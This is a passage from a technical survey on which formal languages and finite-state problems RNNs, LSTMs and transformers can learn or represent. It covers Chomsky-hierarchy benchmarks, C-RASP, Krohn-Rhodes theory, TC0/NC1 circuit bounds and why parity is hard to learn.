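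They also looked for the automaton inside a plain RNN that had learned parity. Its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the answer so far and the most recent symbol. The smallest automaton for parity has only two states, so the network had split each of them in two. Tests of the network's behaviour could not have revealed this split.

A neural network's stack can do things that an ordinary stack cannot, because its entries are lists of numbers and its actions can be mixed. On bucket sort, the RNN with a stack kept several counters at once by mixing pushing with doing nothing. Another network, with a more complicated stack, scored 100% on a context-sensitive task even when the researchers reduced the stack to a single entry. The type of memory added to a network therefore corresponds only approximately to a level in the hierarchy.

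### Where the hierarchy mispredicts

Transformers do not fit the hierarchy. They solved bucket sort, a context-sensitive task, but scored 52.0% on parity, which a two-state automaton can solve. They did best on tasks where symbol order doesn't matter or only a few positions do. Order doesn't matter for parity either, but parity has the further difficulty that changing any one symbol changes the answer.

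Delétang and colleagues examined a transformer on cycle navigation to see why it did better than guessing but still failed. Its first layer averaged over the whole input, so it computed the proportion of each type of move instead of the number. One extra step forward changes the proportion of forward moves by 5 percentage points in a string of 20 moves, but by only 0.2 points in a string of 500. The network's internal states for the five places became harder to tell apart as the strings got longer.

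LSTMs also did better than their expected level on some tasks, such as bucket sort. They can use their memory cells as counters, and bucket sort requires only a count of each digit. In theory, a machine with two counters can compute anything a Turing machine can, but LSTMs don't seem to learn such elaborate solutions in training. The LSTM scored 60.9% on reversing a string, for example.

A transformer's score also depends on how it produces its answer. In the main experiment, it produced all the output symbols at once. When Delétang and colleagues had it produce them one at a time and read each one back, as language models do, its score rose from 52.8% to 100% on duplicating a string but fell from 91.9% to 40.4% on bucket sort. It still could not reverse a string. The change had little effect on most of the recurrent networks' scores.

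### Training networks as recognizers

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies languages by the machines that can recognize them, but the networks in this study converted one string into another. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) point out that the results therefore concern a similar hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. Their benchmark, FLaRe, instead tests whether networks can tell if a string belongs to a language. It has 18 languages, many based on the earlier tasks.

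Training a recognizer requires examples of invalid strings, and Delétang and colleagues had avoided recognition partly because there is no general way to choose a sufficient set of invalid strings. Random strings are usually too easy to reject, so Butoi and colleagues use them for only half of the invalid examples. They make the rest by inserting, deleting or replacing a few symbols in a valid string, then checking that the result is invalid.

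The researchers trained networks on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. They used separate *validation* strings to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. In one experiment, the validation strings also had at most 40 symbols, so neither training nor selection used longer strings. The researchers take this as a test of inductive bias. In the other experiment, the validation strings had up to 80 symbols, which favoured networks that worked beyond the training lengths. This is closer to a test of *expressivity*, or whether the architecture can represent a solution at all.

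Each cell of the table shows the average accuracy in the inductive bias experiment, followed by the best accuracy in the expressivity experiment. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Language | Level | Transformer | RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | Regular | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 |
| Parity | Regular | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Cycle navigation | Regular | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.93 |
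| More 1s than 0s | Context-free | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| A string, a marker, then its reverse | Context-free | 0.64 / 0.87 | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
| A string, a marker, then a copy | Context-sensitive | 0.63 / 0.86 | 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.69 / 0.95 |
| Binary addition | Context-sensitive | 0.64 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.92 |
| Bucket sort | Context-sensitive | 0.63 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.96 | 0.69 / 0.83 |

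The RNN and LSTM usually did better than the transformer, which again failed parity. No architecture was perfect on any language above the regular level except the language of strings with more 1s than 0s, which only requires counting. The transformer's score of 1.00 on that language is rounded up.

Scores above 0.90 can be misleading. On binary addition, the RNN and LSTM misclassified only strings with the right format and the wrong sum, so a network that had learned the format but not how to add could get a high score. On cycle navigation, all three architectures similarly had trouble rejecting strings that were correct except for the final position, although the RNN and LSTM had scored 100% when Delétang and colleagues had them output that position.

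The ranking of the architectures changed on several tasks. The LSTM was best at bucket sort in the earlier study but worst at it in FLaRe's expressivity experiment. How well an architecture produces answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it checks them.

The first number in each cell is an average over 10 networks and the second is the best of 40, so the second would probably be higher even if both used the same validation strings. The gap between them therefore does not isolate the difference between inductive bias and expressivity.

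### What a failure can show

Reporting the best of many networks can show whether an architecture can learn a task at all, but it hides how often training succeeds. In the study by Delétang and colleagues, the transformer's best score on bucket sort was 91.9%, but its average over the 10 seeds was 35.7%. The RNN with a tape scored 100% on binary addition at best and 74.3% on average. The hierarchy is still visible in the averages, although far fewer networks reach 90%.

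The transformers' failures may also be due to *positional encodings*, the signals that mark each symbol's position. A network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols has never received the signal for position 300. Delétang and colleagues suspected this was the main problem, because the first layer's activations looked very different on strings of 150 symbols than on strings of 40.

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) addresses poor generalization to longer strings by giving each training string random position numbers, in increasing order, from a range larger than any test string will need. The network therefore sees large position numbers without training on long strings, and the method generalized to longer strings much better than earlier encodings did. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling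 Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, use random fractional positions and also report better results.

However, positional encodings are unlikely to be the whole problem. Delétang and colleagues tried five options, including no encoding, and the transformer didn't solve parity with any of them.

The networks in these studies were also small. The main transformer had five layers, and those in FLaRe had about 64,000 parameters. Delétang and colleagues tried up to 25 layers and ten times as much training, but the transformer never scored above 52.0% on parity. Butoi and colleagues found that larger networks were usually no more accurate. These trials are evidence that increasing size alone does not solve the problem, but they covered a narrow range of sizes and did not change the basic training method.

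A more serious problem is that training can miss a solution that exists. *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) discusses the language of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. An LSTM can represent a counter that recognizes this language, but in one earlier experiment, LSTMs trained on up to 100 of each letter began to accept invalid strings at around 256. Numerical precision does not explain this, since even a 16-bit number can hold much larger counts. Other researchers showed that for some simpler RNNs, the weights that count correctly are not an optimum of the usual training objective, so we would not expect more of the same training to find them.

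Lan and colleagues got better results on some languages with an objective that rewards networks for being simple as well as for predicting the data. In earlier work, they trained a network this way on 500 samples with at most 22 of each letter and found evidence that it was correct for any number. The method failed on other languages, possibly because the search did not find the best network. Differentiable stacks also helped, but only partly.

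Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that when a network fails to generalize, weights that would solve the task may still exist. Their results are best understood as predictions about an architecture combined with a training method. That combination matters to anyone who wants to know what kind of world model ordinary training is likely to produce.

### A better predictor for transformers

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a better account of when transformers generalize, using a small programming language called C-RASP. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. It can use positions only in limited ways, such as checking the previous symbol or whether a position is odd.

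"A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers" proves that if a C-RASP program can solve a task, an idealized form of training will eventually produce transformers that generalize to longer inputs. Among the transformers that are right on all strings up to half the maximum length, this training picks one that is nearly the simplest by a particular measure. Once the training strings are long enough, that transformer is also right on strings up to the full length. The theorem doesn't give this length, and ordinary training doesn't explicitly select the simplest network.

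The corridor of four rooms has a short C-RASP program. At each point in the walk, it subtracts the number of L's so far from the number of R's. It then counts how often this difference has been below 0 or above 3, and accepts the walk if the count is zero. Removing the upper limit gives a program for the endless corridor, which no finite automaton can recognize.

No such program exists for the light switch, or even for an easier switch with separate "on" and "off" buttons and a "wait" input that does nothing. The light is on if the last button pressed was "on", so a two-state automaton can follow it. But any number of waits can come after the last press. A C-RASP program can look back directly only a fixed distance, and beyond that it can only count, so it has no general way to find the most recent press. According to this theory, transformers should therefore generalize better on the endless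 corridor than on this two-state switch, which is the opposite of what the Chomsky hierarchy suggests.

Huang and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and evaluating them on strings of up to 150. They found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages they used and proved that no program exists for the other four. The transformers generalized only on the 13 languages with programs. The theory also correctly predicted that transformers would generalize when copying strings without repeated symbols but have trouble when symbols repeat. It predicted generalization much better than the standard measures of a regular language's complexity did.

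That result applies to transformers with absolute positional encodings or none, which may be why it differs from the 100% accuracy that Delétang and colleagues reported for duplicating strings. They attribute their result to relative encodings, which represent the distance between two symbols. C-RASP's predictions are therefore most reliable for the types of transformer that the theorem covers.

### Writing out the steps

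A transformer can also write intermediate steps before it answers, which researchers call *chain of thought*. In principle, this lets it compute anything a Turing machine can. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) ask whether a transformer can learn such computations from short examples and then perform them correctly on longer ones.

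With a fixed set of symbols and standard positional encodings, the C-RASP guarantee provably covers only problems in TC0, a class that fixed-depth circuits can solve, even when the transformer uses chain of thought. Transformers without chain of thought have the same limit. Chain of thought therefore increases what a transformer can represent, but not necessarily what it can learn to do at every length.

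One obstacle to following a Turing machine is that the transformer has to find the latest value written in a particular cell of the tape, which may be far back in its notes. The switch with two buttons poses the same problem. Kraus and colleagues suggest giving each cell its own name, called a signpost, and recording only changes of value. If a cell starts at 0 and the notes contain more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, the cell now holds 1. The transformer can then count the changes instead of finding the latest one.

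Transformers can provably learn to simulate any Turing machine in a way that generalizes to longer computations, if they have enough signposts for inputs of any size. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch with chain of thought did not generalize to longer inputs on parity, evaluating logical formulas or tracking rearrangements of objects. Signposts and records of changes improved the results. Using the same formats in prompts also helped existing language models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

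### Context-free languages without a left-to-right stack

A pushdown automaton reads a string from left to right, but a context-free language can also be recognized in parallel. In *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) divide the problem of parsing a string into smaller problems, solve them at the same time and combine the answers. Each division can at least halve the size of the largest piece, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

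Jerad and colleagues prove that a transformer can recognize every context-free language if it repeats some of its layers and has blank symbols after the input to use as working space. The general construction needs a number of blanks proportional to N^6, where N is the input length, or around 10^12 blanks for 100 symbols. If every valid string can be parsed in only one way, as in most programming languages, N^3 blanks are enough, but the transformer must repeat the layers more times.

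The trained networks benefited much less than the theory might suggest. The table shows the best accuracy from five seeds when the number of blanks is proportional to the length of the string.

| Language | Ordinary transformer | Repeated layers | Repeated layers and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then as many b's | 90 | 94 | 93 |
| Balanced brackets, two types | 83 | 84 | 87 |
| Palindromes | 68 | 67 | 72 |
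| True logical formulas, operators last | 67 | 75 | 75 |

The largest improvement was on logical formulas written with each operator after the values it applies to. This fits the theory, which predicts that repeated layers are enough for that language even without blanks. But 75% accuracy is still far from learning the rule, so finding the solution through training remains a problem.

Other papers add stacks directly to neural networks. *StackTrans* (2025) places stacks between the layers of a transformer and tests the model on natural language and the tasks from Delétang and colleagues. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) combines stacks with RNN, LSTM and transformer language models.

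### The hierarchy as a test of language models

Researchers also use the hierarchy to test large language models, which can read a machine's rules in a prompt. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 115 tasks. In a typical task, the model reads a description of a machine that recognizes palindromes and must report how many steps the machine takes on the input abba, which state it ends in and how many marks it makes. The model must get every part right. The best model, OpenAI's o3, did so on 27.8% of tasks.

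Dong and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that performance falls strictly from one level of the hierarchy to the next. They divide the context-free tasks into deterministic ones, where the machine never has a choice of moves, and nondeterministic ones, where it sometimes does.

| Model | Regular | Deterministic context-free | Nondeterministic context-free | Context-sensitive | Recursively enumerable |
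|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 33.3% | 20.7% | 28.6% | 25.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 6.9% | 19.0% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.8% | 18.3% | 21.9% | 9.1% | 9.5% |

GPT-5 did better on the most complex level than on either type of context-free task, and DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the simplest level. Each type has only 15 to 29 tasks, so small differences mean little. A task's level also doesn't indicate how many steps the model has to trace, and a long run of a simple machine can be harder to follow than a short run of a complex one.

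Newer models have since overtaken all 12, so the scores are weak evidence of what language models can do now. The test also measures a different ability from the earlier experiments. The 12 models were given the rules and had to apply them without mistakes, whereas the networks that Delétang and colleagues trained had to discover the rules from examples.

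## Degrees of difficulty among finite-state problems

Every problem that a finite automaton can solve is at the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, but these problems differ greatly in difficulty for transformers. The number of states does not explain the differences. A classification that mathematicians developed in the 1960s, which sorts automata by how their updates combine, fits the results better.

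### Memory and sequential steps

The Chomsky hierarchy sorts languages by the memory needed to recognize them. A transformer rarely lacks memory, since every layer can attend to the whole input so far. It is limited mainly by the number of steps it can perform in sequence, which depends on its number of layers and not on the length of the input. A language high in the hierarchy can therefore be easy for a transformer if a few rounds of parallel computation are enough to recognize it.

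Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proves results about transformers with *hard attention*, in which each attention head copies information from only the highest-scoring position. Such a transformer can recognize strings made only of 1s, because one head can look for a 0. It can also recognize some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which no finite automaton can do. It uses position numbers to check that the first half contains no b and the second half contains no a. But it cannot recognize parity, the light switch problem, at every length, although the automata for parity and for strings of 1s both have two states.

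For any hard-attention transformer, Hahn's proof fixes a small fraction of the input symbols so that they receive nearly all the attention. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with input length. In a long enough string, at least one unfixed symbol therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping it changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network is wrong about one of the two strings. The argument fails for the task of recognizing strings of only 1s, because fixing a single symbol to 0 determines the correct answer regardless of the other symbols.

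### From an automaton to its transition monoid

To compare automata by how their updates combine, mathematicians look at what each input does to every state. Pressing the light switch, for example, sends "off" to "on" and "on" to "off". A string x defines a function τ_x from states to states, where τ_x(q) is the state the automaton reaches from q after reading x. The *transition monoid* is the set of all such functions, with the operation of applying one after another. Zimmermann (2020), in *On Krohn-Rhodes Theory for Semiautomata*, defines a monoid as a set with an associative operation and an identity element. Here the identity is the function defined by the empty string, which leaves every state unchanged.

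The light switch has a transition monoid with two elements, "toggle" and "do nothing". A string with an odd number of presses toggles the switch, and a string with an even number does nothing. The monoid for the switch with separate "on" and "off" buttons has three elements: "set to on", "set to off" and "do nothing".

The corridor of four rooms has 31 elements. Two walks are the same element if they have the same effect from every starting room. RL and RLRL are the same, since both return a walker who starts in room 1, 2 or 3 to that room and send a walker who starts in room 4 into the wall. RL and LR are different, because LR fails from room 1 instead. Every element except the one that rejects all starting rooms is determined by three numbers: how far the walk goes to the left of its start, how far it goes to the right, and where it ends. If the two distances add up to s, there are s +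 1 ways to divide s between left and right and s + 1 possible end points, so there are (s + 1)² elements for each s. A walk that is valid from at least one room has s between 0 and 3, which gives 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30 elements, and the rejecting element makes 31.

State tracking now means multiplying the inputs w1, w2, …, wn, which are elements of the monoid. Algebraists call the task of computing this product the *word problem*. Applying the product to the start state gives the final state. Because multiplication is associative, a machine can multiply the first half and the second half separately and then combine the results, so it need not go through the inputs one at a time.

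Automata with the same number of states can have different monoids. Following one ball under five cups takes five states, the same number as the corridor. Swaps can produce all 120 rearrangements of the cups, and further swaps can undo any of them, but nothing in the corridor can bring back a walker who has hit the wall.

### The Krohn-Rhodes theorem

In 1965, Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a chain of elementary machines can imitate any finite automaton. The chain is a *cascade*, in which each machine receives only the input and the current states of the machines before it. It needs only two kinds of machine, the flip-flop, which is the switch with "on" and "off" buttons, and machines whose transition monoid is a *simple group*. A group is a monoid in which every element can be undone, and a simple group is one that cannot be broken down into smaller groups, much as a prime number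 cannot be factored into smaller numbers.

For example, a cascade of two light switches can count from 0 to 3 and then return to 0. Every press toggles the first switch, but it toggles the second only if the first was on just before the press. Starting from (off, off), four presses give (on, off), (off, on), (on, on) and (off, off), which are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 0 in binary with the lowest digit first.

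### Four levels of state tracking

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, the November 2026 paper that introduces StateBench, uses the theorem to sort finite-state problems into four levels. Each level includes the ones before it and adds a new building block. The paper compares these building blocks to ways of changing a variable in a program.

| Level | Change to a variable | New building block |
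|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Write a value once, as in `let x = 4` | U1, a flag that can be set but not cleared |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite it with a new value, as in `x = 2` | U2, the flip-flop |
| Solvable ("soluble" in the paper) | Increase it from its old value, as in `x = x + 3` | Z_p, addition modulo a prime p |
| General | Swap two variables, as in `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Simple groups in which order matters |

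**R-trivial.** A monoid M is r-trivial if xM = yM implies x = y. This means that once an input has changed the combined effect of the string so far, no later input can restore it. In U1, for example, which has the elements 1 and 0, any product that includes a 0 is 0, so 1·1·0·1 = 0. Order can still matter, as when a player must pick up a key and then reach a door. One flag records the key, and a second records the door only if the first is already set. The flags start at 00, and the inputs "door, key, wait, door" take them to 00, 10, 10 and 11 in turn. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) compares this type of memory to a checklist.

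A monoid is **aperiodic** if repeating any element x eventually has no further effect, meaning that x^n = x^(n+1) for some n. U2 is aperiodic. Its elements are 1, a and b, and the last a or b in a product determines the result, so a·1·b·1 = b. The corridor is also aperiodic. For example, four steps to the right bring every walker to the wall, so a fifth has no effect. But the corridor is not r-trivial, because RL has a different effect from R, while RLR has the same effect as R.

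**Solvable.** With addition modulo 5, the updates +3, +4 and +1 take a variable from 0 to 3, then 2, then 3. Repeating +1 cycles through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0 without ever settling. The light switch is the smallest example, with addition modulo 2. The wrapping matters more than the form of the instruction. If `x = x + 1` and `x = x − 1` have no effect at the limits of the range, the variable behaves like a walker stopped by the walls of a corridor, and the problem belongs to the easier, aperiodic class.

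The order of swaps matters when cups are rearranged, but that alone doesn't put a problem at the top level. Rearranging three or four objects is solvable, because a cascade of counters can track it. Five is the smallest number of objects that such a cascade can't track. The obstacle is a group called A5, the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

A5 is hard because of how its elements combine, not because of its size. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) compares it with two other groups of 60 elements: addition modulo 60, where the order in which elements are combined is irrelevant, and a solvable group where that order matters. Since all three groups are the same size, size can't explain any difference in difficulty between them.

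### TC0 and NC1

Circuit complexity can measure how many sequential steps each level requires. A circuit is a network of logic gates, and its *depth* is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Gates at the same depth can work at the same time. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length.

*TC0* is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, these circuits can use threshold gates, which check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. Parity is in TC0 because a circuit can compute it with the same depth for any input length. One row of threshold gates checks whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on. The next gates work out the exact number,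 and a final gate outputs 1 if that number is odd.

*NC1* allows only gates with at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every finite-state problem is in NC1 because a circuit can turn each symbol into its element of the transition monoid, then repeatedly multiply neighbouring elements in pairs until one remains. With 1,024 symbols, this takes ten rounds of multiplication.

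Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and most theorists believe that NC1 is larger, although nobody has proved it. All solvable finite-state problems are in TC0. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the others are as hard as anything in NC1.

### How shuffling cups can evaluate logic

Barrington showed that tracking rearrangements of five objects is *NC1-complete*, meaning that it is in NC1 and that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every other problem in NC1. The key step in his proof turns a logical formula into a series of these rearrangements.

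Take two shuffles of five cups. Shuffle A moves the cup in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5, and 5 back to 1. Shuffle B moves the cups around a different cycle, from 1 to 3 to 5 to 4 to 2 and back to 1. To compute "p and q", carry out these instructions:

1. If p is true, perform A.
2. If q is true, perform B.
3. If p is true, undo A.
4. If q is true, undo B.

If only p is true, A and its reversal cancel out, and if only q is true, B and its reversal do. But if both are true, the four shuffles together move the cup in position 1 to position 3, the one in 3 to 2, the one in 2 to 5, the one in 5 to 4, and the one in 4 to 1. A ball that starts in position 1 therefore ends in position 3 exactly when p and q are both true.

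The result is again a cycle through all five positions, so it can serve as A or B in a larger formula. "Not" needs only one more shuffle. Each level of "and" makes the sequence up to four times longer, so a formula with log₂ n levels needs about n² shuffles. This is short enough that anyone who can track the cups efficiently can also evaluate any formula of this depth efficiently.

The method fails with four cups. Combining two shuffles and their reversals in this way always gives a shuffle from a smaller group, and after three levels of nesting, the result always leaves every cup in place. Enough nesting has the same effect in every solvable group, which is why Barrington's construction needs a non-solvable one.

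### What follows for transformers

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and *log precision*. Log precision means the number of bits for each value grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store a position or a count. By Barrington's theorem, TC0 circuits can track five cups through any number of swaps only if TC0 equals NC1. So unless the two classes are equal, no single transformer of this kind can solve the problem at every length.

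Liu and colleagues prove a version that allows a different network for each input length. Networks with a fixed number of layers cannot track a non-solvable automaton unless TC0 = NC1, even if their width grows polynomially with input length.

These results depend on an unproved assumption. Merrill and colleagues point out that nobody has proved that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC0. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) write in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* that the equivalent question about regular languages has been open for 40 years.

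The results also concern unlimited lengths. They imply that each network must eventually fail, but not that a particular transformer will fail after 20 swaps, or after 1,000. Multiplying in pairs takes only ten rounds for 1,024 swaps, so a network with a few dozen layers could in principle handle very long sequences. The theorem does not cover a transformer that writes down intermediate steps, because the number of sequential steps can then grow with the input.

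### Why parity is hard to learn

Parity is one of the easiest problems in TC0, so circuit complexity does not explain why transformers repeatedly fail to learn it. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer by hand that recognizes parity with perfect accuracy, so transformers can represent the solution. Parity is hard to learn because changing any one symbol changes the correct answer, while attention tends to give each symbol less influence as the input grows.

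Delétang and colleagues found this weakness in the transformer that averaged over moves on a ring. Changing one symbol out of n shifts an average by only 1/n. Hahn proved a general version of this for ordinary *soft* attention, which spreads its weight over many positions. Under certain assumptions about the network, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the activations at any other position by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. As inputs get longer, the network's answers to questions like parity therefore become less confident and approach a coin toss.

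This cannot be the full explanation, for two reasons. First, real transformers include *layer normalization*, which rescales activations to a standard size and can greatly magnify a tiny difference. Chiang and Cholak used it to push their network's output probabilities as close to 0 or 1 as they liked. Second, transformers easily learn to report the first symbol of a string, which the 1/n limit would also make hard.

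Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, give a better explanation, based on *average sensitivity*. For a given string, count the positions where flipping the symbol would change the correct answer, then average this count over all strings of length n. For strings of three symbols, the averages are:

- 3 for parity, because every flip changes the answer;
- 1.5 for whether most symbols are 1s, because no single flip matters for 000 and 111, and two of the three flips matter for the other six strings;
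- 1 for reporting the first symbol.

For strings of length n, the average is n for parity, grows in proportion to √n for the majority question, and stays at 1 for the first symbol.

Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function only if its weights are large or its layer normalization strongly magnifies differences. For parity, the required weights or magnification grow with the input length, so any random change to the weights, however small, will on average greatly alter the network's answers once the inputs are long enough. If the two possible answers are coded as 1 and −1, the average squared change for parity in a wide network is at least close to 1. A squared change of 1 is equivalent to moving from a confident answer to the midpoint between the two answers.

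The networks that compute parity are therefore isolated points in the space of possible weights. Training moves the weights in small steps and tends to settle where small changes barely worsen performance, so it is unlikely to find one of these points. Even if training comes close to a solution that works at every length, any remaining error will make the answers wrong once the strings are long enough.

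Their experiments agree with the theory. They trained transformers on four functions, with inputs of 4 to 30 symbols, and measured how much random changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect increased steadily with length. For the other three functions, it was far smaller and hardly increased. When they trained networks on parity with 25 symbols, the sensitivity to weight changes rose suddenly just as the error dropped to zero.

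Writing down the answer after each symbol removes the problem, because each new answer depends only on the previous one and the current symbol. In this version of the task, changing the weights had little effect even at lengths of about 300.

The proof covers only transformers in which every position can attend to the whole input, whereas most language models attend only to earlier positions. It also describes which solutions are fragile but does not analyze the training process, so the theorem does not establish that fragile solutions are hard to learn, though this is a plausible inference.

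Sensitivity matches one boundary in the four-level hierarchy. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* cites a proof that a word problem's sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length if the monoid is not aperiodic, and more slowly if it is. But sensitivity does not explain every failure. The switch with "on" and "off" buttons has low sensitivity, because usually only the last press and any waits after it matter, yet it is hard for transformers on long inputs.

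### Precision and the type of attention

Theorists have placed transformers at nearly every level below the top one. Their results differ because their proofs make different assumptions, mainly about how precisely a transformer stores numbers and how it divides its attention. Standard softmax attention gives every position some weight. *Averaging hard attention*, an idealization, divides the weight equally among the positions tied for the highest score.

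| Attention | Precision | Finite-state problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Fixed, with idealized addition | Exactly the r-trivial ones |
| Softmax | Fixed, with rounding after each addition from left to right | At most the aperiodic ones |
| Softmax | Fixed, except while adding up inside attention | All r-trivial ones and some other aperiodic ones |
| Softmax | Log precision | At most the solvable ones, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
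| Averaging hard | Log precision | Exactly the solvable ones, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |

Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell proved the result in the first row. Nowak and colleagues reach a similar result in a way that helps explain it. They treat a head as if it read the input from left to right, keeping one running total of the attention weights and another of the weighted values. Its output is the second total divided by the first. The total of the weights can never decrease, and with a fixed number of bits it eventually becomes so large that rounding removes any further addition. If the head also ignores the values that go with those lost weights, its memory can never return to a state it has left.

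An attention head divides a weighted sum of values by the sum of the weights, and ordinary computer arithmetic rounds both totals. A weight can be too small to change the sum of the weights while its value still changes the weighted sum. Nowak and colleagues show that a head can use this rounding effect to overwrite what it remembers, as a flip-flop does. If the other parts of the network can compute any function they need, such transformers can solve every aperiodic problem. They cannot compute parity, whatever their depth, width or number of heads. Parity requires alternating between two states for as long as a 1 repeats, but both totals eventually settle when an input repeats, so the head cannot keep alternating.

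This result shows what rounding makes possible, but there is no reason to expect training to find such a delicate solution. It also shows that "fixed precision" does not fully describe a transformer, because the order of the additions matters. Reversing that order gives a mirror-image class of problems.

Tie-breaking also matters for hard attention that selects a single position. Yang and colleagues review earlier proofs that such transformers recognize the aperiodic languages in general, but only the r-trivial ones if they resolve ties in favour of the leftmost position. A network can use the leftmost press of a button to detect whether anyone has ever pressed it, but tracking the flip-flop requires finding the latest press.

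### Where C-RASP fits

The third row of the table corresponds to C-RASP, the small counting language that predicts when transformers generalize to longer inputs. C-RASP matches none of the four levels. It can express every r-trivial problem and some aperiodic ones, such as the corridor, but not the flip-flop. It can also express some problems that no finite automaton can solve, such as the endless corridor.

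Yang and colleagues determined exactly which regular languages C-RASP includes. These languages are built from brackets nested up to a fixed depth instead of from flip-flops. If R is replaced by an opening bracket and L by a closing bracket, the walks that start and end in room 1 of the corridor are exactly the balanced strings of brackets nested up to three deep. Yang and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether C-RASP includes a given regular language, in time polynomial in the size of the language's monoid.

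Their results explain why transformers generalize to longer strings on only one of two languages whose automata look very similar. The first language consists of any sequence of the blocks ab and aabb, and the second of any sequence of ab and bbaa.

In the language with aabb, the strings a and aab both contain one more a than b, so they cannot be told apart by counting. They lead to different states, however, because another a is allowed after the first but not after the second. From either state, the input ba leads to the first state and baab leads to the second. These inputs therefore set the state as a flip-flop's inputs do, and C-RASP cannot track a flip-flop. In the language with bbaa, the strings b and bba both contain one more b than a. But the next symbol must be b after the first and a after the second, so no continuation is valid for both, and there is no hidden flip-flop.

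To test the theory more broadly, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 125 regular languages to predict the automaton's state after every symbol. Training strings had up to 50 symbols, and test strings had up to 500. Accuracy stayed almost perfect well beyond the training lengths on languages in C-RASP but dropped quickly on the others.

For each language, the researchers chose the network settings that did best on the longest strings and plotted the best of up to five successful runs. The high scores are therefore less typical of ordinary training, but the failures are stronger evidence because even the best runs did not generalize. The networks had no positional encodings, so the results may not apply to every type of transformer.

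At the other end of the range, transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision can solve every finite-state problem in the solvable class. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves this by building a block of layers for each elementary machine and stacking the blocks into a Krohn-Rhodes cascade. Such transformers can do no more than TC0 circuits, so if TC0 and NC1 differ, they cannot solve any finite-state problem outside this class.

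This theorem implies that a fixed number of layers can compute parity, which C-RASP excludes. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns only what some choice of weights could compute with ideal attention. In practice, C-RASP has been the better guide to what ordinary training produces.

### Open problems

The limit on tracking five cups is conditional on TC0 and NC1 being different, which has not been proved. If they were proved equal, the current reason for believing in the limit would disappear, but transformers might still be unable to solve the problem, because they may be weaker than TC0 circuits.

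Even if the classes differ, nobody knows exactly which finite-state problems softmax attention can solve with log precision. The class of solvable problems is an upper limit. Averaging hard attention reaches this limit, but softmax attention may not, because it always gives some weight to irrelevant positions. Of the gaps in the table, this one is the most relevant in practice, because real language models use softmax.

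Huang and colleagues proved their guarantee only for problems in C-RASP. The claim that transformers fail on problems outside C-RASP rests on experiments, and a new training method or positional encoding could produce exceptions. The algebraic approach of Nowak and colleagues also does not cover positional encodings. If the same symbol can have a different effect at each position, the automaton's inputs no longer correspond to fixed elements of a monoid.

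## How transformers compute an automaton's state

Some transformers track an automaton's state almost perfectly over a hundred inputs, although they have far fewer than a hundred layers. They cannot be applying the updates one at a time, so they must combine them in some other way. The method matters for the question of world models because it determines what the network stores along the way and where it makes errors.

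### Three ways to follow eight swaps

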